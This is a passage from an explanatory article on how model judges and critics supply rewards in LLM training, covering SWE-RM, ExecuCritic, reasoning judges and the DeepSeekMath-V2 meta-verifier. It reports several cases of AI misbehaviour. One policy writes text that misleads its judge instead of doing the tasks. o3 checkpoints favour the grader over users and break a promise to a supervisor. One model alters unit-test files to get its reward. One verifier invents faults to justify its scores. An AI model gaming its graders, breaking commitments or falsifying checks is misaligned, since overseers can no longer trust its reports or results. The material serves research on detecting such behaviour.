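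Scores rose after feedback in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. Qwen3-30B gave more useful feedback than GPT-OSS-20B every time. But the experiment didn't compare feedback with a plain request to try again, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt. The judge had also seen the rubric the grader would use, which helped it choose relevant hints even though it couldn't quote from it.

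Using the judge to choose among finished answers also helped, beating a single answer by 7.8 points on average with four candidates and by 17.2 points with 40. Judging unfinished answers was less dependable. When the judge guided Llama 3.1 8B step by step on scientific questions, the model scored 40.5 to 54.8 points, compared with 55.1 without guidance.

### A judge can pick winners and still train badly

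A judge that is good at choosing the best of several programs may still give a poor reward for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges of coding agents' work on real software issues. Each judge read the full record of an attempt and gave the probability that it had solved the issue. Using the judges to choose among several attempts raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when each judge supplied the reward for training a policy, one policy improved steadily and the other's training collapsed.

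Choosing a winner requires only that a good attempt get the top score, while training uses the scores of all the attempts. The judge that provided the better reward had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other judge's and was about three times better calibrated. AUC is the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it gives a 0.9 probability of success will succeed.

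Two judges are too few to show whether AUC or calibration mattered more. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a reward model by how well it picks the best candidate. Shum and colleagues then trained a judge on many more examples, with both properties in mind. When they added its scores to the reward from tests, the trained model solved 3 percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified than a model trained with tests alone.

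### ExecuCritic: trust the critic when the tests agree

*ExecuCritic* keeps its critic accurate by training it alongside the policy, so the training data includes the policy's current mistakes. The policy writes eight programs for each task, and software runs them on the tests. The critic learns to predict which programs pass, to score passing programs higher than failing ones, and to name the type of failure.

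The critic's score also changes the policy's reward, but only as far as the tests support it:

adjusted advantage = A + α · ρ · S

Here A is the usual advantage computed from the tests, and S is the same quantity computed from the critic's scores. The weight α is fixed at 0.5. The rank correlation ρ measures how well the critic's ordering of the programs matches the test results, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for a perfect match.

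Both cases below use the same four attempts at `gcd`, one of which passes. In the first, the critic scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so ρ is about 0.82. In the second, an unreliable critic scores them 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, and ρ is fixed at 1, so training relies fully on its scores.

| Attempt | Tests only | Good critic, with ρ | Bad critic, always trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | +1.73 | +2.40 | +0.92 |
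| Fails, middle score | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Fails (two attempts) | −0.58 | −0.91 | −0.17 |

The good critic separates failed programs that the tests treat as equal. The bad critic weakens the reward for the correct program and almost removes the penalty for two of the failures. Calculating ρ for the bad critic would give about −0.82, which would reverse its scores and produce the same advantages as the good critic.

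The paper calls this calibration, although ρ checks only the order of the scores, not whether they are accurate probabilities. The ablations with Qwen3-8B show how much the check adds. The first column is the average share of problems solved on six programming benchmarks, and the second is the share of GitHub issues resolved.

| Training | Programming problems | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with tests only | 44.9% | 14.6% |
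| ExecuCritic without the critic's score in the reward | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Critic always trusted (ρ = 1) | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Critic trained first, then the policy | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Full ExecuCritic | 48.3% | 18.3% |

Adding the critic's score raised the result by only 0.8 points when training always used it, but by 3.1 points when its influence depended on agreement with the tests. Training the critic and the policy together also worked better than training them one after the other. The full system beat plain GRPO by 3.4 points, but it also ranks and retries programs after training, so the 3.1-point gain is a better estimate of what the critic adds to the reward.

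The critic helped even though it wasn't very accurate. Its AUC was 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the time it would score a random failing program above a random passing one. But the method works only where tests exist. If all eight programs fail, their test results are the same, so ρ is undefined and can't justify trusting the critic. The adjusted advantage is also a single number for the whole program, unlike the token-level rewards described earlier.

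### What does training do to a judge's mistakes?

When correct answers are rare, a judge with a small error rate can still give a large share of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 20 right. A judge that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept those 20 and about 10 others. It is right on 99% of the attempts, but about a third of the rewards go to wrong answers.

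Training then makes all 30 kinds of answer more likely. If answers that the judge wrongly accepts are easier to produce than correct ones, they can come to make up most of the model's output. Measuring the judge's accuracy on an older, fixed set of answers won't detect this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this process using judges trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. They trained policies on general instructions with these judges and scored the results with GPT-OSS-120B. Agreement in the table is measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

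| Judge used for training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policies' final scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.89 | High |

Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement still scored badly. Their own judge gave them almost the maximum reward while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed this drop but didn't prevent it.

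Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the high-scoring policies and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled the judge. GPT-OSS-120B still scored these answers highly after several changes to its instructions. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

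A second model judge is therefore a weak safeguard if it misses the same errors as the first. If no one had read the outputs or checked them in some other way that didn't rely on a model's judgment, the researchers could have mistaken this policy for their best result.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy can also learn a more general strategy than exploiting a particular judge's mistakes, which is to work out what the grader will reward and do that, even when the user or developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect when the grader rewards what everybody wants, because a model that follows its developer then behaves the same way as one that follows the grader.

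Højmark and colleagues therefore created cases where the grader and users disagree. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals stating that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. If the documents gave only the grader's preference, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might conclude that users want the same thing.

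The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some others. The models' choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

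Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

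| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy and miss how much its honesty depended on the grader. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

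Rewards from tests can strengthen this tendency too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B that learned to alter unit-test files to get its reward. On short Python tasks, the gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

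The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But the result identifies a risk that a more accurate judge wouldn't necessarily remove. If the grader is accurate, a policy that follows the grader gets the same rewards as one that follows its developer, so training on those rewards doesn't favor following the developer.

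### Checking that the faults in a critique exist

The judge itself may also learn the wrong lesson from its reward. Arbiter learned to guess when its reward depended only on the verdict, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a related problem with judges of mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's:

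R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets the full reward for giving it 0, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then assesses whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Mathematical experts had rated earlier analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1 to provide its training data. The verifier's reward became

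R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the reward is the product of its terms, a judge that gives the correct score but invents a fault to justify it now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects the invention.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. A test of score accuracy alone would have missed this apparent improvement. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so the rise could partly reflect analyses that earn high ratings without being better. Ratings by experts who hadn't taken part in the training would be stronger evidence.

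A second check also reduces the human work needed to label new proofs. The verifier writes several analyses of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

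The model that writes the proofs learns from the same judges. It also reviews each of its proofs, and the proof determines 76% of the reward and the review 24%. A proof that deserves 0 can earn up to 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately, but earns nothing if the model describes it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate review earns 1.

With many attempts and repeated checking, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model without the meta-verifier, so it's unclear from the scores how much of this success came from checking the critiques.
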